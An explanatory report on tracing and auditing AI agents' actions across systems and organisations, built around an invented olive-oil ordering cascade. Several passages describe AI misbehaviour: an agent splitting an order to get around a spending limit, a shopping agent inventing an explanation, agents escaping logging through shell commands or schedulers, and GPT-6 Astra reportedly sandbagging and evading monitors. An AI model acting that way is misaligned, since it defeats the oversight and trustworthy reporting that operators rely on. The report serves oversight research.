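# Tracing the actions and decisions of AI systems to catch failures before they spread

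## What it means to trace an AI system, and why timing matters

Tracing an AI system means recording each step it takes and linking the records so that a person can follow an outcome back to the steps, inputs and parties that produced it, and forward to whatever it affected. Engineers call this traceability and have built it into ordinary software for years. It has become more urgent for AI because many AI systems now act as well as write. They send messages, change files, place orders and hand work to other systems, and a mistake in one of those actions can reach several organisations' computers before anyone checks.

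### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define the term similarly and add that an agent may delegate tasks to other agents and works with "little to no human oversight". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. The model picks the next step and the tools carry it out. A tool call is one request by the agent to outside software, such as a database query, a payment or a file change. The user who sets an agent to work may be a person or another agent, which may itself be working for a third.

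AI agents increasingly use tools that modify something, rather than tools for looking things up or reasoning. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software, and found that tools that modify something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The study used downloads as a proxy for use because it couldn't observe whether agents then called the tools. Software-related tools made up 90% of usage, so purchasing and payments account for only a small share for now.

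### One wrong order

A retailer might use a purchasing agent to keep its shelves stocked. The shop needs 240 bottles of olive oil, which the supplier's catalogue lists as "case of 12". The agent mistakes a case for a single bottle and orders 240 cases at 9:00 a.m., which is 2,880 bottles, twelve times what the shop needs. The supplier's agent confirms the order 40 seconds later, a payment agent pays for it at 9:05, and a scheduling agent books a truck at 9:30.

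Three agents in this chain do their jobs properly, but with a wrong number. The confirmation matches the order, the payment matches the confirmation, and the truck is big enough for the load. Engineers call the general pattern a cascading failure, in which a failure in one part of a connected system causes failures in others, which cause more. This one is harder to spot than an outage because nothing stops working.

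The olive oil example is invented, but it closely resembles a reported case. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes an investor, Matt Smith, whose shopping agent added four cartons of 18 eggs to his groceries. When Smith asked why, the agent replied that it could find no note explaining the choice. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on his list, but Smith pointed out that the list had no such line. The agent's explanation after the fact was a wrong guess. According to the agent, Smith had checked out the cart himself, so a human approval step was in place but did not catch the mistake.

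A café in Stockholm had similar trouble on a larger scale. Futurism's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, which relays Associated Press reporting, describes an experiment in which the start-up Andon Labs gave an agent a $21,000 budget to run the café. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a business with a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. If she is right, the agent could not have checked its past purchases without a record kept outside the model.

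Each case involved a single agent, and people bore the consequences directly. There is less evidence about chains of agents. Bengio and colleagues write that errors can propagate between agents, and that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time. But they note that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited".

### Logs, traces and audit trails

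A log is a time-ordered list of events from one system. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for software records, says that logs on their own usually lack context, such as where a piece of code was called from. The retailer's log might contain an order for 240 cases at 9:00:00, and the supplier's log a confirmation at 9:00:40. Neither entry shows that the order caused the confirmation.

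A trace links the records of all the steps that one request set off, across every system they touched. The record of a single step is called a span, and it contains the step's start, its end and a pointer to its parent, the step that caused it. The root span covers the whole request. In the example, the root span is the restocking job, and the spans beneath it are the catalogue lookup, the order, the confirmation, the payment and the truck booking. Someone puzzled by the truck could follow the pointers back to the catalogue line. For agents, the useful steps to record include some that ordinary programs lack. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists every call to the model, every tool call, every read or write of the agent's memory, and every branch in its decisions.

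Developers mostly read traces to repair their own software, whereas an audit trail lets someone else check later what happened, who did it and under what authority. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires a chronological record good enough to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from beginning to result. A trace does not automatically qualify as an audit trail. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that the parent-child links in a trace capture which step led to which, but the tracing standard does not define who delegated what to whom. The trace would show that the payment followed from the order, but someone would have to record separately whether the payment agent had permission to spend that much.

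Observability is a property of a system, while monitoring is something people or programs do, though the two words are often used interchangeably. A system is observable if outsiders can understand its behaviour by querying its records, even to answer questions nobody planned for. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use "monitoring" for any kind of measurement of a system in operation, and acknowledge that the field is only beginning to develop common terminology. A narrower sense matters more for stopping a cascade of failures, in which a monitor is a person or program that reads records and raises an alert or blocks an action. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes monitoring software that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts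 the agent or calls in a human.

Rao and colleagues give two reasons why testing before release cannot replace tracing. Testers mostly work in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and an AI system may behave differently on the same input from one run to the next. The purchasing agent may have read "case of 12" correctly in every test its developers ran.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

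*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which discussions of AI oversight tend to blur. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

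Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. They illustrate it with a company's agent that reads customer records and emails someone on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. If the company cannot reconstruct what the agent did, nobody can establish whether it broke a rule or who should be held responsible. Observability alone is not enough, because a dashboard may display every prompt and tool name and still leave out who approved the action.

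Nian and colleagues break auditability into five dimensions, none of which is speed. They measure the delay between a violation and the moment an auditor establishes it, but only as a sign of audit quality, so a system with a long delay can still count as auditable. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means a retailer could have fully auditable agents and a flawless account of the olive oil order, and still receive the 2,880 bottles.

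### Six conditions for stopping a cascade

Tracing can explain a cascade on fairly easy terms. To stop one while it is still running, six things have to hold.

1. The step is recorded. The misreading happens inside the model, where nobody can watch it directly, but software can keep the catalogue text the agent received and the order it sent. Even this much is far from standard. Partnership on AI, in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that the frameworks developers use to build agents do not consistently generate the records that companies need.
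2. The records are linked. Four agents and at least two companies handle the order. If the supplier's records carry no reference to the retailer's, the trail ends at the company boundary.
3. The records can be trusted. Someone with a reason to hide the mistake, or a faulty program with permission to write to the log, must not be able to change an entry unnoticed.
4. A sign appears before most of the harm. Here it does: the quantity is twelve times what the shop needs, and that is visible the moment the order goes out. Had the agent bought the right number of bottles of a rancid batch, the first sign might have been a customer's complaint.
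5. Someone or something notices in time. Detection delay is the time between a failure and the moment when a person or program able to act on it notices. A buyer who reviews orders at the end of each day would see the wrong quantity at once, about eight hours late.
6. The source can be found and stopped. Cancelling the truck does nothing about the purchasing agent, which may misread the next catalogue line in the same way ten minutes later.

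Each condition can fail separately, so a company can do well on each one and still have only about an even chance of meeting all six. For illustration, if each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would hold together only 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). The conditions are unlikely to be independent, since a company that records carelessly probably links and protects its records carelessly too, but all six will still hold together less often than any one of them does.

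Assigning blame after a failure requires less than catching the failure before it spreads. An insurer or a court that investigates the olive oil six months later needs only the first three conditions and half of the sixth, which is finding the source. It doesn't matter to them whether a sign appeared early or whether anyone was looking.

It makes a big difference to the retailer. In the first 40 seconds, the retailer might be able to withdraw the order before anyone accepts it. After that it needs the supplier's agreement, after five minutes it also needs a refund, and after half an hour it must cancel a truck as well. Partnership on AI classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible actions, and uses reversibility as one of three factors that decide how closely an agent needs watching. The other two are the stakes of the agent's actions and its affordances, which are what its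 design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. On the sixth condition, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work against agents whose actions have irreversible consequences.

### Why not restrict agents instead?

A sceptic can accept all six conditions and conclude that the approach is too fragile to rely on. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue for monitoring in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, but they present this objection fairly. On this view, developers should constrain agents by design, through sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment where it cannot touch real systems) and limits on what the agent can do.

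Restricting what a system can do has an advantage over monitoring it, because a restriction has no detection delay. If the retailer's ordering software refuses any quantity above three times the usual one, it blocks the order for 240 cases without anyone having to step in. Monitoring has weaknesses that more effort may not fix. *Regulating AI Agents* notes how hard it is for people to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) observes that an AI monitor has the same reliability problems as the agent it supervises.

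Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints depend on someone predicting the failures, and that monitoring is for failures nobody can predict. The quantity limit works because somebody thought about quantities. If the agent had ordered exactly 20 cases and sent them to a branch that closed last year, the limit would not have stopped the order. Limits also have to allow legitimate orders. The shop may well want 240 cases before Christmas, and a manager who lifts the limit for December also lets the misread order through.

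The reply is right but slightly overstated. A spending cap limits the loss from a misread unit, a fraud or a software bug alike, so the person who sets it has to foresee the kind of harm but not its cause. Monitors need foresight too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that monitors built on fixed rules have limited coverage of new kinds of failure. The records themselves have a firmer advantage over restrictions, because an investigator can use a good trace to answer new questions after an unexpected failure, while a restriction addresses only the problem its designer had in mind.

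Few people propose choosing only one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists sandboxing as a need alongside infrastructure for identifying agents and safety work on whole systems. One tool can also do both. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human, and keeps a protected record in every case. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, members of the same group built the tool, and the attacks were chosen in advance, so the perfect score is weak evidence about failures nobody foresaw.

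## What a record of an action and a decision must contain

A log can list every step an agent took and still be useless to an investigator. Suppose the retailer's log entry for the olive oil order records only that the purchasing agent called the ordering tool at 9:00:00. The entry shows that an order went out, but not the product, the quantity or who allowed it, so nobody could tell this order from a good one.

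### Five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor wants to reach to the evidence it requires. A complete verdict states what the action was, the context in which the agent took it, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each of these five parts needs its own kind of evidence, which gives the five dimensions of auditability.

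| Dimension | The auditor's question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the share of necessary fields that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows, and how much of the run the missing phases took up |
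| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The share of rules an auditor can decide from the record, and the delay between a violation and that decision |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task, and the average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | The strength of protection, on a four-level scale from none to digital signatures, and the time it takes to verify |

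A system counts as auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on seven of these ten measures. The other three (average chain length, verification time and delay) only describe how good the audit is. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so two companies could both call their agents auditable and keep very different logs.

Lifecycle coverage is easy to underrate, and existing tools neglect it more than most of the other dimensions. Suppose 240 cases of the oil cost $23,040, and the ordering software refuses any order above $5,000. The agent tries to order all 240 cases, and the software refuses. The agent then places five orders of 48 cases at $4,608 each. A log of completed orders would show only five purchases within the limit. An auditor needs a record of the refused attempt to see that the agent got around the limit.

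Gaps in a log are also ambiguous. A missing approval could mean that nobody approved the order or that the software didn't log the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary to tell these cases apart, and they treat the problem as open.

### Covering an action is not the same as recording it

The two measures of action recoverability give different results in practice. Action coverage is the number of relevant actions that left any trace in the record, divided by the number of relevant actions that took place. Record fidelity is the fraction of an action's necessary fields that the record preserves, averaged over the actions that left a trace.

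The retailer's agents look up the catalogue, place the order, pay, and book the truck. Suppose reconstructing each of these four relevant actions requires five fields: the tool, the arguments sent to it, the result, the caller and the time. A log with only the tool and the time for every action has perfect coverage and a fidelity of 0.4. A log that has all five fields for the order and records nothing about the other three actions has a coverage of 0.25 and perfect fidelity.

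The log with poor coverage is much more useful to someone who wants to know how much oil is on its way. But neither log shows the cause of the mistake, because the words "case of 12" are in the result of the catalogue lookup. One log omits all results, and the other omits the lookup.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the retailer requires prior approval for orders above $5,000. Its log records the time, agent, product, quantity, price and supplier's reply for every order, but has no field for approvals. An auditor who finds the order for $23,040 can't tell from the log whether it broke the rule.

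Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes when an auditor checks a rule against a record: the system complied, the system violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable. An auditor can decide a rule only if the relevant entries together contain every field the rule requires. Nian and colleagues therefore prove that the outcome is always "undecidable" when a required field is missing from every entry that could be relevant to the rule.

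This follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable", and Nian and colleagues concede that it is not a deep result. It matters in practice because one missing field can keep several rules from being fully decidable. If the retailer's records have no approval field and four of its ten rules mention approval (such as for large orders, new suppliers, refunds and changes of delivery address), at most six rules are fully decidable. Logging ten times as many orders would not help, because every new entry would lack the same field.

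Without a record of approval, an auditor could clear all the small orders but none of the large ones, where the rule matters most. An order for $1,920, the price of the 240 bottles the shop needed, complies whether or not anybody approved it. A high-fidelity record can have the same gap, because fidelity counts only the fields needed to reconstruct an action's effect. Approval isn't one of those fields, since 240 cases arrive with or without it.

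The approval field has to hold an explicit "none" when nobody approved, because a blank could also mean that an approval wasn't recorded. The rule requires prior approval, so the field also needs the time of the approval. It has to tie the approval to one particular order, or an agent could reuse last week's. The retailer has to add the field beforehand because, as Nian and colleagues point out, no later analysis can restore a field that every entry omitted and that left no trace elsewhere. The manager's inbox might happen to contain an approval, but the retailer can't rely on that.

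All of this applies to rules that a program can check mechanically. "Order only what the shop needs" is a sensible rule, but no single field in the record shows whether an order followed it. Without a spending limit, the olive oil order might not break any mechanical rule.

### Eight fields for one order

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a format for such records. Every action gets an entry with eight fields, including what the model proposed and who asked for it. Here is how the olive oil order might look, with invented details.

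| Field | What it holds | Entry for the faulty order |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Place order: olive oil, 240 cases |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks that ran, their verdicts and the policy version | Approved-supplier check, version 7: allow. No check of order value |
| Human approval | Whether a person approved, who, when, and what the person saw | None requested |
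| Execution | The exact call that ran | Order for 240 cases, $23,040, sent at 9:00:00 |
| Effects | The observable outcome | Supplier's reply at 9:00:40: confirmed |
| Context provenance | The sources and tool results the agent used, with fingerprints of retrieved content, and the environment | Stock report: 240 bottles needed. Catalogue: "case of 12". Live system |
| Code provenance | Versions of the agent program, its tools and its add-on packages | Agent 4.2, ordering tool 1.9, no add-ons |
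| Delegation provenance | Who asked the agent to act, a link to that request, and the limits of its authority | Restocking job set up by the shop manager. Above $5,000 only with approval |

With this entry, an investigator could explain the order in minutes without asking the agent anything. Intent and execution match, so the software between the model and the supplier passed the number on correctly. The context shows that 240 bottles were needed and that the product comes in cases of 12, but the agent ordered 240 cases. The approval field is "none", and the delegation field shows that an order of this size required approval, so the auditor can now record a violation.

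A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a text. If the context field holds only a fingerprint of the catalogue page, someone can use it to confirm that a copy of the page is genuine, but can't recover the page from it. If the supplier rewords the page the next day and the retailer kept no copy, the words "case of 12" are lost.

Separate fields also make records much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the automatic check that had evaluated it. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search on the structured field returned only the correct one. When they asked whether another agent had delegated the harmful action, the text search returned 13 events, one of them correct, and the structured search again made no errors.

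These comparisons favor the recorder, as Bindschaedler and colleagues largely acknowledge. They designed the failures and the queries themselves, and they compared the recorder with plain logging, although a company might already have a mature audit system. They also replayed five real runs of a coding agent to check the recorder's speed, but those runs contained no approvals or delegations. The fields that matter most for the olive oil order have therefore been tested only on invented data.

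### Where to record

The format does not specify how an action gets into the record. Software can capture the action inside the agent, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the operating system, or at the service that receives the request. Capture at each of these places misses different information.

The simplest place to record is usually inside the agent's own software. Commercial tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse log prompts, responses and the tool calls that the agent's framework declares. A log made here can contain the catalogue text exactly as the model received it. But *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can escape this kind of logging with a single shell command, an instruction that the operating system carries out directly. The log would show that the agent ran a script, but not which files the script changed. Logging inside the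 agent's software also assumes that the agent cooperates, which is a poor assumption if someone has taken it over.

A gateway, such as Aegis, is a program that every tool call is supposed to pass through. Refused attempts and human approvals pass through it along with completed calls, so it is the obvious place to fill in the approval field. But Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder never captures an action that bypasses the gateway, and that they did not aim for completeness. As future work, they suggest hardware that can prove to outsiders which software the gateway is running. That would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

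The gateway also misses some of the context. The catalogue lookup passes through the gateway because it is a tool call, but an instruction that a developer wrote into the agent's prompt does not.

Recording in the operating system captures an agent's actions on that machine however it carries them out, but those actions can be hard to interpret. An ordinary system monitor can't distinguish an agent writing a sales report from one writing a malicious program, because the request that explains the difference is encrypted between the agent and the model. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to capture both the messages and the system activity. It uses eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One set of probes reads the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and the model's replies just after decryption, and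 another records files, programs and network connections.

AgentSight then infers which message led to which action. It checks whether the agent's process started the program that acted, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model, and whether names in the reply appear in the action. On three coding tasks, this slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

That method fails when an action happens long after the model reply that led to it. The purchasing agent might set up a standing order by writing "240 cases, every Monday" into the computer's scheduler, then shut down. On Monday the scheduler, which isn't part of the agent, places the order, days after the model's last reply. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that AgentSight fails to trace actions like this back to the model. The paper's own tool attaches a label to every file the agent writes,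 and any program that later opens the file inherits the label. Monday's order would then carry a pointer to the model exchange that caused it.

AgentLoupe slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. It traced the delayed action back to its origin in two staged attacks, but two cases are thin evidence. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels spread too far or fail to spread, and a label on half the files on a machine would be of little use. An operating-system record also covers only one machine, and a company that rents its agent as an online service usually can't install anything in the kernel.

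The supplier's order system holds the best evidence of what the agent caused. It records the quantity that arrived, the time, and everything the supplier did next, and a fault on the retailer's side cannot alter those records. It contains nothing about refused attempts, what the shop actually needed, or the missing approval. Details can also be lost as information passes between systems. In an example from Nian and colleagues, someone forwards an agent's output into a ticketing system, which strips out the information about how the agent produced it.

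Recording actions in one place is not enough, but comparing records from two places can expose gaps in either. If the supplier's monthly statement lists 31 orders and the retailer's gateway recorded 30, one order bypassed the gateway. Bookkeepers have long compared bank statements with their own ledgers for the same reason. I don't expect many retailers to install kernel probes, but most could manage a gateway and a monthly comparison.

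### Why a rerun may not reproduce a decision

A decision happens inside the model, so an investigator can get no closer to it than knowing the input, the output and which model was used.

The inputs include the user's request, the model's standing instructions, the catalogue text, earlier results and anything from the model's memory. A change in any of these could have changed the order. The model version matters because a provider may replace a model while keeping its name. The settings matter too, especially the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Bindschaedler and colleagues define code provenance to cover the agent's program, tools and packages. Their definition doesn't list the model or its settings, so the retailer would have to add them.

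Even with a perfect copy of all this, a rerun may produce a different order. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment and usually draws one at random, so an early draw can send the rest of the text in another direction. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, but small differences can remain because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different sequence gives slightly different totals, and a busy server may change the sequence depending on which other requests it is processing. If two fragments have nearly equal probabilities, that can be enough to change which one the model picks. The catalogue page may also have changed since 9:00.

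This limits what a rerun can prove. If the agent misreads "case of 12" once in every 50 attempts, twenty reruns would show no error about 67% of the time (0.98 to the twentieth power), and the retailer might wrongly conclude that the agent is fine. It would take about 150 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Only the output saved at 9:00 is evidence of what the agent did that morning, because reruns measure how often it tends to make the mistake.

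### Does the model's written reasoning belong in the record?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer or act. For the olive oil order, it might include a line such as "the shop needs 240, so I will order 240 units", which would give the investigator the explanation they need.

Specialists disagree about whether to keep the model's reasoning text. The experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on safety research priorities advise developers to log it, including how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out and record only the action the model proposed. They argue that reasoning text varies too much between providers and versions to serve as a stable record, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that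 providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

The case for logging the text depends heavily on its faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects the reasoning that actually produced the answer. These objections don't address that question, and many companies would accept the legal trouble if the text reliably showed why an agent acted.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three causes of unfaithful reasoning: the model may justify an answer after settling on it, the text may help the model compute without showing how the computation works, or the text may carry hidden information. The egg-buying agent invented its explanation after the purchase. Writing the reasoning before the action rules that out, but the model can still use it to justify a choice it has already made.

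Researchers commonly plant a cue to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. They might add a note that the user prefers a certain answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the note. If the answer changes but the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the result depends on where and how the cue reaches the model. A good score on exam questions may therefore be weak evidence about a purchasing agent whose cues come from supplier catalogues. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the thinking text and the final answer diverge in models with public weights, which is a reason not to treat the agent's closing summary as a substitute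 for the reasoning before it.

A retailer can't simply look up how faithful its model is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different measures, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include results in its safety framework reports. Outsiders can run some of the missing tests, and one group has tested 18 leading models.

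The evaluation group METR argued in a 2025 blog post that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful". It can omit much of what drove the model and still reveal the model's mistake. Monitorability may therefore be a more useful property for oversight. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, treats monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) holds that a good result on either property does not establish the other.

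I find METR's reply persuasive for ordinary mistakes like the olive oil one, where the model has nothing to hide. I find it less persuasive for misconduct, where the latest evidence counts against it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the value of a clean text

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most capable widely deployed model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

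According to OpenAI, the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which testers told the model to evade, and there was no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. The point about adversarial tests is only partly reassuring, because the system card reports the decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Astra also drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because if the monitors behind the flags rely partly on the written reasoning, a model that reveals less would draw fewer flags for the same behaviour.

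This problem was foreseeable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". The problem may also get worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that safety experts worry about Astra's looped design, in which the model passes its work through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer read a model's reasoning steps.

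The written reasoning in a log is better evidence that a mistake occurred than that none did. Suppose one order in 100 is wrong, and the reasoning looks suspicious in 60% of wrong orders and 1% of correct ones. Suspicious reasoning then raises the chance that an order is wrong from 1% to about 38%, which is high enough to justify a phone call to check. Reasoning that looks clean lowers it only to 0.4%. If the model's reasoning comes to reveal just 30% of its mistakes, suspicious reasoning still means a 23% chance of error, but clean reasoning leaves a 0.7% chance, little better than the 1% without reading it.

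So the retailer should keep the reasoning where its contracts and privacy duties allow, and label it as written by the model. An auditor can use it as a lead, but should base the verdict on the other fields and never clear an order on a clean chain of thought alone. Drawing on Astra, OpenAI also calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

One such technique does not rely on the model's own explanation. If the retailer has recorded the inputs, model version and settings, it can disconnect the ordering tool and rerun the morning's task 1,000 times with the catalogue's original wording and 1,000 times with "case (contains 12 bottles)". If the agent orders the wrong amount 20 times with the original wording and once with the new, the original wording contributed to the mistake.

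## Linking records across agents and organisations

A retailer with a complete record of a faulty order it placed still can't see what the supplier did with that order. To link the two companies' records, something must appear in both, and the simplest option is a number passed along with the request.

### How an identifier travels with a request

Engineers call this method distributed tracing. Google described its internal tracing system, Dapper, in a 2010 paper, and many later tools copied its basic design of a tree of spans under one shared identifier. In 2020 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, published Trace Context, a common format for passing that identifier between systems from different makers.

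For the olive oil, it would work like this:

1. The restocking job starts. The retailer's software draws a random trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, plus a shorter span identifier for the job itself. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible trace identifiers, so companies can draw their own without coordinating and practically never pick the same one.
2. The purchasing agent places the order. Its software opens a span for the order, gives it its own identifier and enters the job's span as the parent.
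3. The order goes out with an extra header line, `traceparent`. The line holds the format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the order's span, and a flag that shows whether the sender may have recorded the trace.
4. The supplier's software reads the line. It keeps the trace identifier, draws a new span identifier for its confirmation and enters the order's span as the parent.
5. The confirmation carries the same trace identifier to the payment agent, which repeats the procedure, and so does the scheduling agent after it.

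Anyone who later collects all the spans with that trace identifier can rebuild the tree from the parent entries. With letters in place of the long identifiers, it looks like this:

```
A  Restocking job               retailer   8:59:30
├─ B  Catalogue lookup          retailer   8:59:45
└─ C  Order for 240 cases       retailer   9:00:00
   └─ D  Confirmation           supplier   9:00:40
      └─ E  Payment             retailer   9:05:00
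         └─ F  Truck booking    retailer   9:30:00
```

Only the identifiers pass between the two companies, so span D stays on the supplier's computers and the retailer has to ask for it. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the data on an agent's activity is spread across parties that don't share it. A common identifier doesn't change that, but it lets the retailer ask for specific records, which the supplier can find with one search, instead of for everything the supplier did with its orders that morning.

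The recording flag matters more for agents than for ordinary software. Engineers built tracing largely to find slow steps, and a sample is enough for that because a slow step recurs. The first production version of Dapper kept about one request in 1,024. At that rate the retailer would almost certainly have no trace of the olive oil order, which happened once. Srikumar and Nguyen cite sampling in network security, such as logging one packet in 1,000, as an example of how to keep costs down. They also suggest monitoring most heavily where the stakes are highest, which suits purchasing agents better. The retailer could sample jobs that only look things up and keep every trace that contains an order. However, software often decides whether to keep a trace when the job starts, before anyone knows whether it will lead to an order. The retailer would therefore have to hold all spans for a while,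 then discard most of those from jobs that placed no order.

### When one system drops the identifier

Suppose the supplier's software ignores the header and sends its confirmation without a trace identifier. The payment agent then starts a new trace. Spans A, B and C are now in the original trace, D is only in the supplier's log, and E and F are in the new trace.

The retailer still has all five of its own spans, but someone trying to explain the truck can trace it back only to the payment. Being unable to trace forward is worse for anyone trying to stop a cascade, because a buyer who spots the wrong order at 9:40 sees no payment or truck beneath it and may conclude that a call to the supplier will fix the problem.

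An order number can partly solve this. If the supplier quotes the retailer's order number in its confirmation, the retailer can match C with D and E by hand, as companies matched paper orders with invoices. This works only for steps that produce a document, so it doesn't help with a lookup or with one agent asking another for advice. Someone also has to know which field to match in each system, and the truck is already on its way while they do the matching.

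Some systems drop the identifier on purpose. The W3C standard allows a company to restart the trace when a request enters its systems. A decent reason to do so is that anyone can write anything in the header, so the identifier doesn't prove where a request came from.

### Why clock times do not settle what caused what

Sorting everybody's logs by time is not a reliable substitute for identifiers, because computers' clocks disagree. If the supplier's clock runs 50 seconds slow, its log shows the confirmation at 8:59:50, and sorting by time puts it ten seconds before the retailer's order.

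In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Leslie Lamport (1978) replaced clock time with a relation he named "happened before". One event happened before another if it came earlier in the same process, or if it was the sending of a message and the other was the receipt of that message. The relation also carries along a chain, so if a lookup happened before an order and the order happened before a confirmation, the lookup happened before the confirmation. If no such chain connects two events in either direction, Lamport calls them concurrent, whatever their timestamps.

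He also showed how to number events so that the numbers are consistent with this relation. Each system keeps a counter and raises it by one at every event. Every message carries the sender's count, and the receiver sets its own counter to one more than the larger of the two. Suppose the purchasing agent sends the order at count 3 while the supplier's counter stands at 1. The supplier logs the receipt as 4 and sends its confirmation at 5. A payment agent whose counter stood at 0 logs the confirmation's arrival as 6, so the events are numbered in the right order despite the slow clock.

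An event that happened before another always has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened before. For example, a warehouse scanner that has exchanged no messages might log a pallet as event 2, and that pallet had no influence on the order.

Parent links in a trace establish the order of events, as Lamport's message rule does, because the supplier can record span C as a parent only after receiving C's identifier. An investigator should therefore use the links for sequence and the clocks for durations. Durations measured across companies need some caution, since a 50-second clock error is larger than the 40 seconds in which the retailer could have withdrawn the order. Trading rules limit clock error for similar reasons.

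Timing is even less reliable when many agents share a machine. If ten agents on one server each act several times a second, the half-second window that AgentSight uses to match actions to model replies will include many unrelated actions.

### What a step relied on

"Happened before" means that one event could have influenced another, not that it did. Ordinary traces of agents are weakest at showing whether it did. In the tree above, the catalogue lookup and the order are siblings, and both point to the restocking job because it called them. No link runs from the order to the lookup, although the misreading of "case of 12" connects the two steps.

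Nian and colleagues describe this gap as structural: a trace records what each step did, but an investigator has to infer what that step relied on. *Externalization in LLM Agents* gives a more optimistic account, listing links from each action to its causes among the things that agent observability typically involves. Nian and colleagues' description is closer to what the tracing standard provides, because a parent entry records who called whom and developers don't have to record more.

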